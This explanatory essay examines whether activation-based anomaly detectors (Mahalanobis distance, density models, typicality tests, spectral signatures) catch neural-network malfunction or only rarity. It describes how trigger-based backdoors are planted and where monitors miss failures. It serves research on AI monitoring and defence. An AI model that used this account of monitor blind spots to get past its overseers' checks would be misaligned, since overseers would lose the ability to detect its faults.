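# Do detectors of unusual neural-network activations detect malfunction or only rarity?

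## What does it mean for activations to be unusual, and for a network to malfunction?

Activation-based anomaly detection is a family of methods for monitoring neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and much other modern AI. A detector reads a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs, and raises an alarm when they look different from those recorded earlier on trusted examples. Engineers use these detectors to look for attacks, hidden behaviour and mistakes that nobody thought to test for. Much of their appeal is that they require only a collection of normal cases, so engineers don't need an example of the fault in advance.

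The method relies on inferring that a network has malfunctioned because its activations are unusual. To judge that inference, we need some concepts from machine learning and a few from the philosophy of biology and medicine, where people have argued for decades over whether a diseased organ is anything more than an unusual one.

### How a detector works

A neural network consists of layers. An input, such as a photograph or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies and adds these numbers according to settings fixed during training, applies a simple function, and passes the resulting list to the next layer, and so on up to the output. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is its activation. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number. In some of the language models studied in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised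 LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026), an activation holds about 4,096 numbers. A language model also processes text in small pieces called tokens and produces an activation for each token at each layer, so whoever builds a detector has to choose which layer and token to read. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared the last token of the user's request with the last token before the reply begins, and found different information at the two places.

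The builder of a detector first records the network's activations on a reference set of examples, which defines what counts as normal. Some papers call this the trusted, safe or in-distribution set. The detector then gives each new input an anomaly score, which is higher the less the input's activations resemble those of the reference set, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a typical detector of unusual activations in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They had trained a guard model, a language model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, and wanted to detect conversations too unusual for its labels to be trusted. They ran safe conversations through the guard model, recorded the activations at its final hidden layer, and fitted a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions,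 to them. A new conversation's anomaly score was its Mahalanobis distance, which is roughly how far its activation lies from the Gaussian's centre, adjusted for the spread in each direction. They added a weighted version of this distance to the guard model's own unsafety score and set a threshold on the sum so that 1% of the 2,160 safe, familiar test conversations, or about 22, would be falsely flagged.

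That 1% is the false-positive rate, the share of negative cases that a detector flags. It applies to safe conversations like those used to set the threshold, and may be different for other kinds.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real targets, so researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold. They usually choose the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Six invented conversations with a chatbot are enough to show how it is calculated.

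| Conversation | Anomaly score | Unfamiliar input? | Faulty reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | no | no |
| B | 55 | no | no |
| C | 58 | no | no |
| D | 60 | no | yes |
| E | 70 | yes | no |
| F | 75 | yes | yes |

If the aim is to catch unfamiliar inputs, E and F are the positive cases. Both score higher than all four of the others, so the AUROC is 1. If the aim is to catch faulty replies, D and F are the positive cases, and comparing each with A, B, C and E gives eight pairs. F scores higher than all four, while D scores higher than A, B and C but lower than E, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A threshold of 65 would catch one of the two faults, with a false-positive rate of one in four. AUROC measures how well the scores match a particular set of labels, so the same detector can do perfectly on one set and less well on another.

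### Function and malfunction

Filling in the column for faults requires some idea of what a network is supposed to do. A heart is supposed to pump blood, so pumping is its function. It also makes a thumping noise and adds a few hundred grams to the body's weight, but those are not its function. A heart malfunctions when it fails to perform its function, so a heart that pumps too little blood malfunctions even if its beat is regular.

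Something can be unusual without malfunctioning. A few people have a mirror-image heart on the right side of the chest, and it usually pumps well. An endurance athlete may have a resting pulse of 40, which would worry a doctor in another patient. But if an infection weakened the hearts of most people in a town, weak hearts would be common there and would still be failing. Whether a heart is unusual depends on how it compares with other hearts, while whether it is failing depends on a standard for how hearts should work. Philosophers disagree over where that standard comes from. Some base it on how efficiently the part works in most of the species, and others on what natural selection favoured it for. On the first view, being unusual and failing are more closely related than the examples of the athlete and the town suggest.

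The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft of guidance on the EU's AI Act, defines malfunction from outside the system, by what its maker intended and promised. The definition covers any function of an AI system that does not perform as intended, and any performance below what the provider stated in its technical documentation. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical paper on explaining AI, argues that judging whether a network fulfils its "teleological function", what it is for, requires taking it apart and working out what each component contributes. The two views can disagree because a bad method sometimes gives the right answer, as when a pupil simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

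For image classifiers, the outside standard is the correct label. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, used it to distinguish the images that a network gets right from the images that resemble its training data. One of their networks labelled 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when they brightened the images by a factor of two, and to 37.9% at a factor of four. So the network labelled most of the moderately brightened images correctly, although they look unlike the training data, and mislabelled about 6% of the ordinary ones.

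They also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using their knowledge of where each image came from. In the tests most favourable to this detector, the unfamiliar images belonged to classes the network had never learned, so every label the network gave them was wrong. Even then, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most runs, because those errors were on familiar images.

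### Unusual inputs, harmful requests and failing computations

Papers on detectors tend to use the same word, "anomaly" or "unsafe", for largely unrelated findings. The weakest such finding is that an input is unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish an out-of-distribution input, which comes from a different source than the training examples, from an outlier, which may only be a rare example from the same source. A photograph of an airplane is out-of-distribution for a network trained to tell cats from dogs.

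Even the newness of an input does not follow directly from its activation. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not rewarded the network for telling dogs from cats, and the activations for the two overlapped heavily. A Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Such a detector measures only activations, and the dogs' activations were ordinary even though dogs were new to the network.

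Some detectors target harmful requests. Chen and colleagues build their reference set from safe prompts alone, to try to catch attacks that nobody has catalogued yet, and give high scores to inputs that are atypical of that set. Their algorithm labels any input that scores above a threshold "UNSAFE", so a strange but harmless prompt can get the same label as a dangerous one. On Llama 3 8B, a version of this detector reached an AUROC of 0.937, against 0.972 for a classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples. That is a good result for a method that learns from no unsafe examples. It shows that unusual prompts tended to be harmful in those test sets, and the AUROC would drop in a test with more unusual but harmless prompts.

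Even if the detector picked out harmful requests without error, it would not be a detector of malfunction. Developers train chat models to decline many harmful requests, so a model that refuses a request for nerve-agent instructions is working properly. It would malfunction if it complied, or if it refused a harmless request.

Mishra and colleagues give this distinction a formula. They write the score of a harm monitor as

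score = *a* × judgment + *b* × plan + noise,

where the judgment reflects features of the request that bear on harm, such as its topic or the act it asks for, and the plan is the model's own propensity to refuse. A score that consists mostly of judgment concerns the request, and one that consists mostly of plan concerns what the model is about to do. Neither measures whether the plan is the right one for the request, which is where a malfunction would lie. Their data show how much this matters. Across 15 models, on harmful prompts that had gone through various rewordings, the models refused about 32%, by a count that recognises only stock refusal phrases and so misses some. A faultless detector of harmful requests would have raised an alarm on every prompt, and in at least a third or so of those cases the model had done what its developers trained it to do.

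The hardest target to define is a failing computation, where the fault is in how the network arrives at its output. Searching for such cases is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Erik's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the aim as flagging outputs that an AI produces "for unusual reasons", compared with a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal. It acknowledges that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism.

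In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether detectors can identify a faulty method of answering. They trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to apply a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. They fitted the detectors to easy Alice questions, then scored them on how well they distinguished Bob questions from Alice questions among harder ones. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the detectors could not rely on wrong answers to identify it.

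An earlier version of these data used only the two names, so a detector could do well by reacting to an unfamiliar name, which is only an unusual input. To prevent this, Johnston and colleagues spread the roles over 32 names, 16 for each. On the one model for which they report the comparison, detection with the Mahalanobis distance then got worse or stayed the same on every task but one, so part of the earlier success seems to have come from the names. They state as a hypothesis what most of this field assumes, that anomalous examples produce network behaviour that is statistically an outlier.

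It is also debatable whether the model's wrong answers for Bob are malfunctions. The researchers deliberately trained it to give them, so they count as failures for someone who wants questions answered but not by the standard of the training.

### The four cases

An activation can be ordinary or rare relative to the reference set, and the network can be working or failing relative to what it is supposed to do, which gives four possible cases. Three of them appear in experiments by Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*), in which a language model had to complete factual sentences. They sorted the false completions by how much each depended on what the model had learned about the person or thing named in the sentence. They measured this by blocking the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence and checking how much the model's prediction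 changed.

In the simplest case, the activations are ordinary and the network works correctly. Given "Barack Obama studied in the city of", the model continues with "Chicago". Obama and Chicago often occur together in its training text, and here the association yields a true sentence.

*Ordinary and failing.* Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the model may again continue with "Chicago" through the same association, though the answer is Honolulu. The activations for such errors largely overlap with those for correct answers. On Llama 3 8B, existing methods for detecting false statements distinguished these errors from correct answers with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.69. Those methods use more than a reference set of normal activations, so the figures do not transfer directly to the detectors described above, but they suggest that there may be little to detect. Such errors are also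 common. The model made 1,406 of them and gave 3,506 correct answers.

An activation can be rare while the network is working correctly. Feng and colleagues had 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone correctly flagged none of them, though the test included no unsafe conversations, so it doesn't show whether the model would have caught those. When the Mahalanobis distance was added to the guard model's score, the monitor flagged 98.4%. Feng and colleagues then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set, and the rate fell to 7.6%, although the guard model's handling of Swahili had not changed. The choice of reference set affects whether an activation counts as rare, but not whether the network is failing.

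Activations can be rare and also accompany a malfunction. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model that has learned nothing about any Brenda Johnston may invent "Portland". Cheang and colleagues found that activations for such inventions cluster apart from those for correct answers, and the same detection methods picked them out with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. Such inventions were the most common outcome in the experiment, making up 7,381 of the 12,293 completions by Llama 3 8B, so they are rare only relative to a reference set of correct answers.

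A detector of rarity and a detector of failure would both stay silent when Obama studies in Chicago and both raise an alarm over Brenda Johnston's Portland, so success on such examples can't show which of the two a detector is. To find out whether the detectors in use track rarity or failure, we have to test them on cases like Obama's false birthplace and the harmless Swahili, where only one of the two is present.

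## What do distance and density detectors measure?

The Mahalanobis detector flagged harmless Swahili conversations because their activations lay far from the centre of its reference set. The builder assumes that the reference activations follow a bell curve, and the detector's distance score rises as a new activation becomes less probable under that curve. Other detectors replace the bell curve with a more flexible shape, but nearly all of them also estimate a probability density.

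### From a bell curve to a distance

Density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it is high where examples crowd together. For a single number *x*, the bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*² (the average squared deviation from the mean) has the density

p(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²) / √(2π*σ*²).

Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives a score that rises as the density falls:

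−log p(*x*) = ½ (*x* − *μ*)² / *σ*² + ½ log(2π*σ*²).

Only the first term depends on *x*, and it is half the squared distance from the mean, counted in standard deviations.

An activation *z* is a list of *D* numbers, so its Gaussian needs a list of means *μ* and a covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, write out the same steps for the layers of language models:

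−log p(*z*) = ½ *d*² + ½ log|Σ| + ½ *D* log 2π, where *d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*).

Here *d* is the Mahalanobis distance. The other two terms are the same for every input, so ranking inputs by distance gives the same order as ranking them by improbability under the Gaussian.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the squared Mahalanobis distance of (2, 0) is 2²/4 = 1, and that of (0, 2) is 2²/0.25 = 16. The distances differ because reference points spread more widely in the first direction than in the second, so two units is one standard deviation in the first direction and four in the second. The density at (2, 0) is about 1,800 times the density at (0, 2).

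If the reference activations are Gaussian, the squared distances of new examples from the same source follow a chi-squared distribution with *D* degrees of freedom, so the builder can look up a threshold. For activations of two numbers, the share of ordinary examples with a squared distance above *t* is exp(−*t*/2), so a false-positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of 9.21. At that threshold, the detector flags the point (0, 2) but not the point (2, 0), which has a smaller distance than about 61% of ordinary examples.

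Real activations often don't follow a bell curve. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found many more extreme values in the activations of the image classifier SwinV2-B than in random draws from the Gaussians that best fit them. On such activations, a chi-squared threshold would probably flag more ordinary inputs than intended. Most builders therefore set the threshold from data, as Feng and colleagues did, at the score that 95% or 99% of ordinary examples fall below. This works for any shape of distribution, but it also fixes the rate of alarms on ordinary inputs in advance, so a network that never made a mistake would still set off the detector on 5% or 1% of them.

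The covariance matrix is hard to estimate. For 4,096 numbers it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer reference examples than numbers, some directions show no variation, which would mean dividing by zero. Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding a constant to every variance before inverting the matrix. In the two-number example, a constant of 0.25 would cut the larger squared distance from 16 to 8 but the smaller one only from 1 to 0.94. The choice of constant therefore also affects how heavily departures in low-variance directions count.

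### One bell curve per class

The use of this distance on neural-network activations goes back to *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018). The paper studies image classifiers, whose activations tend to form one cluster per class, so a single Gaussian describes them badly. Suppose that an activation is one number, that cats cluster around −10 and trucks around 10, and that each cluster has a variance of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to both clusters has a mean of 0 and a variance of 101. An activation of exactly 0 would get the lowest possible anomaly score, although it resembles neither a cat nor a truck.

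Lee and colleagues instead compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and score an input by its squared distance to the nearest class mean. In the example, the activation at 0 would score 100. The last step of a standard classifier, the softmax, turns activations into class probabilities. Lee and colleagues assumed Gaussians because a model with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance yields probabilities of exactly the same form. This makes Gaussian activations a natural guess but doesn't prove the assumption, since a softmax can also take activations with other distributions.

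The guess did well in practice. When they labelled images by the nearest class mean instead of the softmax, accuracy stayed about the same. They then trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the distance detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for a method based on the network's confidence in its answer. Combining the distances from several layers and shifting each image slightly towards its nearest class raised its detection rate to 96.4%.

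Later work showed that these scores can depend heavily on properties of the activations that have little to do with what is in the picture. Müller and Hein found that SwinV2-B labels images more accurately than ViT-B16, a similar network (87.1% against 84.5%), but its Mahalanobis detector missed 58.2% of foreign images, against 31.3% for ViT-B16. They traced this to the length of the activation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In SwinV2-B, long activations got high anomaly scores and short ones got low scores, whether the image was familiar or foreign. Images of a single colour, such as all black, often produce short activations, so the detector tended to miss them. Rescaling every activation to a length of one before fitting the Gaussians improved detection across 44 image models.

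Directions that carry no useful information cause another kind of trouble. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, rewrote the squared distance as a sum over directions,

*d*² = *l*₁²/*λ*₁ + *l*₂²/*λ*₂ + … + *l*_D²/*λ*_D,

where each *l* is how far the activation lies from the mean along one direction and each *λ* is the reference variance along it. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and used CIFAR-10 as the foreign set. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the foreign images stood out. In the remaining directions they looked just like familiar ones, but those directions added so much to the total that they swamped the useful 120, and the AUROC was only 0.750.

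Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance:

relative score = *d*² to the class Gaussian − *d*² to one Gaussian fitted to all classes together,

again taking the smallest value over the classes. A direction that does not separate the classes adds about the same amount to both distances and cancels out. The AUROC rose to 0.811. Apart from constants, the relative score is the logarithm of a ratio of two densities, so it no longer measures plain rarity. An activation that is very improbable under both Gaussians can get a low score.

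Ren and colleagues also tracked the ordinary distance while training a network to classify genomic sequences. The distance became worse at detecting foreign sequences as the network improved at its task. Between an early checkpoint and the end of training, the network's accuracy on test sequences rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the detector's AUROC for foreign sequences fell from 0.662 to 0.531.

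Subtracting a background fitted to reference data can't show which directions matter for detecting anomalies. Li and colleagues, whose detector missed the dogs in the previous section, gave the Mahalanobis distance an unfair advantage by choosing the directions that best separated familiar from foreign images. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection of foreign images made detection worse on others, so a builder would need to know in advance what kind of anomaly to expect.

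### More flexible estimates of density

A Gaussian mixture adds together several bell curves, each with its own mean, spread and weight:

p(*z*) = *w*₁ p₁(*z*) + *w*₂ p₂(*z*) + … + *w*_K p_K(*z*).

The builder chooses the number of curves, and a fitting procedure alternates between finding which curve best fits each reference example and refitting each curve to its share of the examples. The method needs no class labels, which suits language models. Chen and colleagues fit a mixture of this kind to activations on safe prompts, ignoring correlations between activation values within each curve.

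Kernel density estimation puts a small bump on every reference example instead of fitting a fixed number of curves. The density at a new point is the average height of all the bumps there, so a point near many examples scores as ordinary and a point far from all of them scores as anomalous. The builder has to choose the width of the bumps. If they are too narrow, every new point looks anomalous, and if they are too wide, none does.

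The local outlier factor estimates the density of reference examples around a point from the distances to its nearest neighbours, then divides the average density around those neighbours by the density around the point. A value near 1 is ordinary. If a new point lies one unit from its nearest neighbours, the factor is close to 1 when those neighbours are also about one unit from each other, and close to 10 when they are a tenth of a unit apart. A distance that is ordinary in a sparse region can therefore be anomalous in a dense one.

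A normalizing flow is a neural network that stretches and bends the cloud of reference examples until it matches a standard Gaussian, with mean zero and variance one in every direction. The network *f* must be invertible, so that each *z* has exactly one counterpart *f*(*z*). The density at *z* is then the Gaussian density at *f*(*z*), corrected for stretching:

log p(*z*) = log p_Gaussian(*f*(*z*)) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*z*|.

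The determinant in the last term is the factor by which *f* expands a small volume around *z*. If the input is a single number and *f*(*x*) = 2*x*, the point 0.5 moves to 1, where the standard bell curve has a height of 0.242. Since *f* doubles lengths, the original points were twice as close together, so the density at 0.5 is twice 0.242, or 0.484. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual way of keeping such a network invertible. Each layer copies half of the numbers unchanged and uses them to calculate how much to scale and shift the other half. The copied half is still there in the layer's output, so anyone can redo the calculation and reverse the step.

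Fitting more flexible shapes to the activations has not improved detection much. Ren and colleagues replaced their class Gaussians with simple flows, which raised the AUROC on their photographs from 0.749 to 0.761. The relative version did worse with flows (0.783) than with Gaussians (0.810). Li, Zhu and colleagues tried mixtures on the layers of language models and found no significant improvement over a single Gaussian. Johnston and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor and a mixture on one set of inference questions, and all three had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.56 when averaged over layers.

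A better fit to the reference activations does not necessarily catch more anomalies, so a poor fit may not explain the remaining errors. Li and colleagues deliberately worsened a good fit by moving the covariance of an image classifier's class Gaussians step by step towards one that treats every direction alike. The fit to the reference data got worse at each step, and detection got better.

They also give a simple example in which each input is a single number. Normal examples have mean 0, foreign ones have mean 2, and both have variance 1. A perfect model of the normal examples flags numbers far from 0, including very negative ones, which are almost always normal. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A wrong model that places the normal mean far below 0 ranks larger numbers as more anomalous, which is the best possible order here, and its AUROC is about 0.92.

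*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion models trained on one billion activations from a middle layer of Llama language models reading web text. Training mixes a real activation with random noise, and a network of up to 3.4 billion parameters learns to estimate the difference between the noise and the original activation. The diffusion loss is the squared error of that estimate. The trained model produces new activations by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. After about 20 steps, these were nearly indistinguishable from real activations in a two-dimensional projection.

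Luo and colleagues built their diffusion model mainly to repair activations that researchers had altered to change a language model's behaviour. They suggest only as a future possibility that a high diffusion loss might flag an unusual activation. Li and colleagues have already tried using an image diffusion model's loss to detect images from outside its training distribution, and it failed badly. Luo's model also treats each token's activation separately, so it could not detect an unusual sequence of individually ordinary activations.

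### The most probable activation is not a typical one

In high dimensions, a point can have high density and still be very unusual. For a Gaussian with 4,096 independent coordinates, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a random draw is a sum of 4,096 terms that average 1 each, so it is usually near 4,096, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90. The mean has the highest density of any point, but its squared distance is 0, about 45 standard deviations below the average, and a random draw would practically never land near it.

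A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows the same effect. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but the coin almost always produces around 600 heads because vastly more sequences have about that many. Similarly, the density of the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian is highest near the mean, but far more volume lies farther out. If the variances are 1, nearly all draws lie in a thin shell about √4,096 = 64 units from the mean.

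A detector that flags only large distances from the mean would give the mean itself the lowest possible anomaly score. The black images that Müller and Hein studied seem to be a practical example, since they got low anomaly scores largely because their activation vectors were short.

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found a version of this problem in density models applied directly to images. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured the likelihood, the density that the trained model gives to an example, in bits per number. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.46 bits per number, while images of house numbers from SVHN averaged only 2.39. An image has 3,072 numbers, so on average the SVHN images got a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high. Glow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood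 than clothing. Two quite different kinds of generative model showed the same pattern, although Glow trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher likelihood.

The odd thing was that models trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything like a house number. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, put this down to the gap between density and typicality. They proposed testing whether inputs belong to the model's typical set, the region whose −log p is close to its average value *H*. An input passes if

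|−log p(*x*) − *H*| ≤ *ε*,

so that a density can be suspiciously high as well as suspiciously low. For a Gaussian with the same variance *σ*² in every direction, the condition reduces to ½ |*D* − ‖*x* − *μ*‖²/*σ*²| ≤ *ε*, which describes a shell at distance *σ*√*D* from the mean. They estimated *H* from the training data and set *ε* by repeatedly resampling held-out data, keeping false alarms near 1%.

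One test averages −log p over a batch of inputs. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten such images. It failed when Glow was trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR photographs, where the likelihoods of the two collections overlapped almost exactly. An input can have the average density of normal examples without resembling them in any other way.

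In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) go beyond the Gaussian shell and argue that the paradox occurs around simple data confined to a thin, low-dimensional surface. Density is probability divided by volume, so a region with very high density can contain almost no probability if its volume is small enough. The paper combines the likelihood with an estimate of the local dimension to detect such cases.

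The effect is also less common outside images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) reports that it was consistently rare across 47 tabular datasets, and attributes this to their fewer dimensions and weaker correlations. A large language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so the first reason does not apply to them.

### Rare in which coordinates?

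Density also depends on the scale used to record the data. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to one metre, and an edge of *x* metres has density 2*x*, so larger cubes are more common. An inspector could instead record the area of a face, *x*², or the volume, *x*³. Any one of these numbers determines the other two, so all three records contain the same information. Converting a density to another scale means dividing it by the rate at which the new number changes with the old one, which is the stretching correction from the flow formula.

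| Quantity recorded | Density for a 10 cm cube | Density for a 90 cm cube |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Face area | 1 | 1 |
| Volume | 6.7 | 0.74 |

A density detector set to flag the rarest 5% of cubes would flag those with edges under about 22 cm if it measured edge length, but those with edges over about 97 cm if it measured volume. If it measured face area, all the cubes would be equally rare, so it would have no basis for flagging one over another.

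Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved general versions of this. Under mild conditions, one invertible change of coordinates makes every point equally dense, and another gives each point any chosen density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests have the same problem because they also rely on density. These results assume that the detector has the true density, so better modelling can't remove the problem. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) includes the same warning for physicists.

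The Mahalanobis distance stays the same if one rotates the axes, changes their units or mixes them linearly, and then refits the Gaussian. Nonlinear changes do affect it, and a neural network applies a nonlinear function at almost every layer. Müller and Hein made a nonlinear change when they rescaled activations to a length of one, which can't be undone because it discards the original length. As a result, different inputs counted as rare.

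In language models, what these detectors measure depends on the layer. Li, Zhu and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the activations at each layer of three models, using ordinary English sentences as the reference set. In the lower layers, the anomaly scores mostly reflected how rare a word was, with common words near the centre and uncommon ones at the edge. The scores depended less on rarity in higher layers, where they rose for errors of grammar and meaning. Sentences that were merely implausible, such as one in which a customer served the waitress, did not stand out at any layer.

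Rarity in a well-chosen layer may well be associated with something that matters. Training shapes a layer's coordinates around a task, and nobody picks them to fool a detector, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge for the features in common use. But then the useful information comes from the choice of representation, which the detector's builder has to justify on other grounds. Le Lan and Dinh recommend comparing two densities, one for normal inputs and one for a background of possible anomalies, because the stretching factor cancels in the ratio. This requires someone to guess what anomalies look like. The relative Mahalanobis distance has this form, but it estimates both densities from the reference set, so it includes no such guess.

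### What goes into each score

| Detector | Taken from the reference set | Chosen by the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Mean and covariance | Layer, token, constant added to the variances |
| Class-conditional version | A mean for each class, shared covariance | Layers and their weights |
| Relative version | The same, plus an overall mean and covariance | Layer |
| Gaussian mixture | Mean, spread and weight of each curve | Number of curves |
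| Kernel density | All the activations | Width and shape of the bumps |
| Local outlier factor | All the activations | Number of neighbours, measure of distance |
| Normalizing flow | Settings of an invertible network | Design of the network |
| Diffusion loss | Settings of a noise-removing network | Amount of noise |
| Typicality test | A density model and its average −log p | Batch size, tolerance |

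No entry refers to a task, an error or a harm. The closest is the class-conditional version, which uses the correct labels of the reference images, but only to sort them into groups. It then measures a new image's distance to the nearest group, without checking whether the network's answer is right. Harm can be taken into account through the choice of reference examples, as when Chen and colleagues include only safe prompts. The formula still measures distance from those prompts, and it would be the same for prompts on any other subject.

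Scientists in other fields use the same scores where nothing has gone wrong. *Distillation of a Normalising Flow into a Compact Symbolic Expression* (2026) describes a flow that scores particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider by −log p, so that the most improbable ones stand out from what established physics predicts. In *Learning What's Real* (2026), astronomers fit flows to representations of about 100,000 galaxies and pick out the least probable galaxies as candidate outliers. They fit a separate flow to each of three representations because a galaxy's rank depends on the representation.

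## What do spectral-signature and activation-clustering detectors measure?

The detectors described so far compare an input with examples that the builder trusts. Sometimes there are no trusted examples because the training data are suspect. Developers often train on images and text from the web or from paid strangers, and an attacker may have slipped examples in. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are two methods of finding those examples. Both compare each training example with others that have the same label, so the suspect data also serve as the reference set.

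The attacker usually wants to plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) describes an attack on a classifier of street signs. The attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a special sticker to the training set, labelled as speed limits. The trained network recognises ordinary stop signs but classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit. Tests on ordinary photographs don't reveal the problem, so the defender tries to find the planted photographs among those labelled as speed limits, delete them and retrain the network.

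### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search for planted examples as follows.

1. Train a network on the whole suspect set.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record their activations at a late layer.
3. Centre the activations by subtracting their mean *μ* from each one.
4. Find the direction *v* in which the centred activations spread the most. This is the top right singular vector of the table that has one row per example and one column per activation value.
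5. Score each example by *s* = ((*z* − *μ*) · *v*)², its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
6. Remove the highest scorers, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of planted examples the defender expects.

The defender repeats steps 2 to 6 for every label and trains a new network on the remaining examples.

The method relies on the planted examples to create the direction of greatest spread. To see when they do, suppose that the clean examples with a given label have mean *m* and covariance Σ, and that the planted ones have the same covariance but a mean shifted by a vector *D*. If the planted examples make up a share *e* of the label, the overall mean is *m* + *eD*. The centre of the clean group is then −*eD* away from the overall mean, and the centre of the planted group is (1 − *e*)*D* away. Each group contributes its own covariance plus the outer product of its offset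 with itself, weighted by its share:

Σ_all = Σ + (1 − *e*) *e*² *DD*ᵀ + *e* (1 − *e*)² *DD*ᵀ = Σ + *e*(1 − *e*) *DD*ᵀ.

The outer product *DD*ᵀ is a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the product of the *i*-th and *j*-th numbers in *D*. Adding it leaves the variance in directions perpendicular to *D* unchanged but raises the variance along *D*, and this extra variance is the spectral signature.

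Suppose the clean activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, the shift has length 10, and 5% of the examples are planted. The variance along the shift is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 5.75, and the variance in every perpendicular direction is 1, so *v* points along the shift. The overall mean is 0.5 from the clean centre and 9.5 from the planted one. An example at the planted centre scores 9.5², or about 90, and one at the clean centre scores 0.25.

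Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the groups if *e* is below one half and

‖*D*‖² ≥ 6*σ*²/*e*,

where *σ*² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. There is then a distance along *v* that fewer than a share *e* of the clean examples exceed, and that fewer than a share *e* of the planted ones fall short of. With *e* = 0.05 and *σ*² = 1, the squared shift has to be at least 120. In the example it is only 100, although the groups are far apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is strict because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for distributions of any shape. Rarer planted examples need a larger shift. At 1%, the squared shift has to be at least 600.

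Tran and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in each of ten classes. For each attack they chose a source class and a target class, such as planes and birds. They drew a small coloured mark (a single pixel, an X or an L) on 250 or 500 images from the source class and added these to the training set under the target label. In the 16 main runs they report, the trained networks gave the target label to between 74% and 99.9% of marked test images, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 92%. One round of removal left no planted images in nine runs and 57 of 250 in the worst. After retraining, the share of marked images that got the target label was within one percentage point of the share for a network trained only on clean data.

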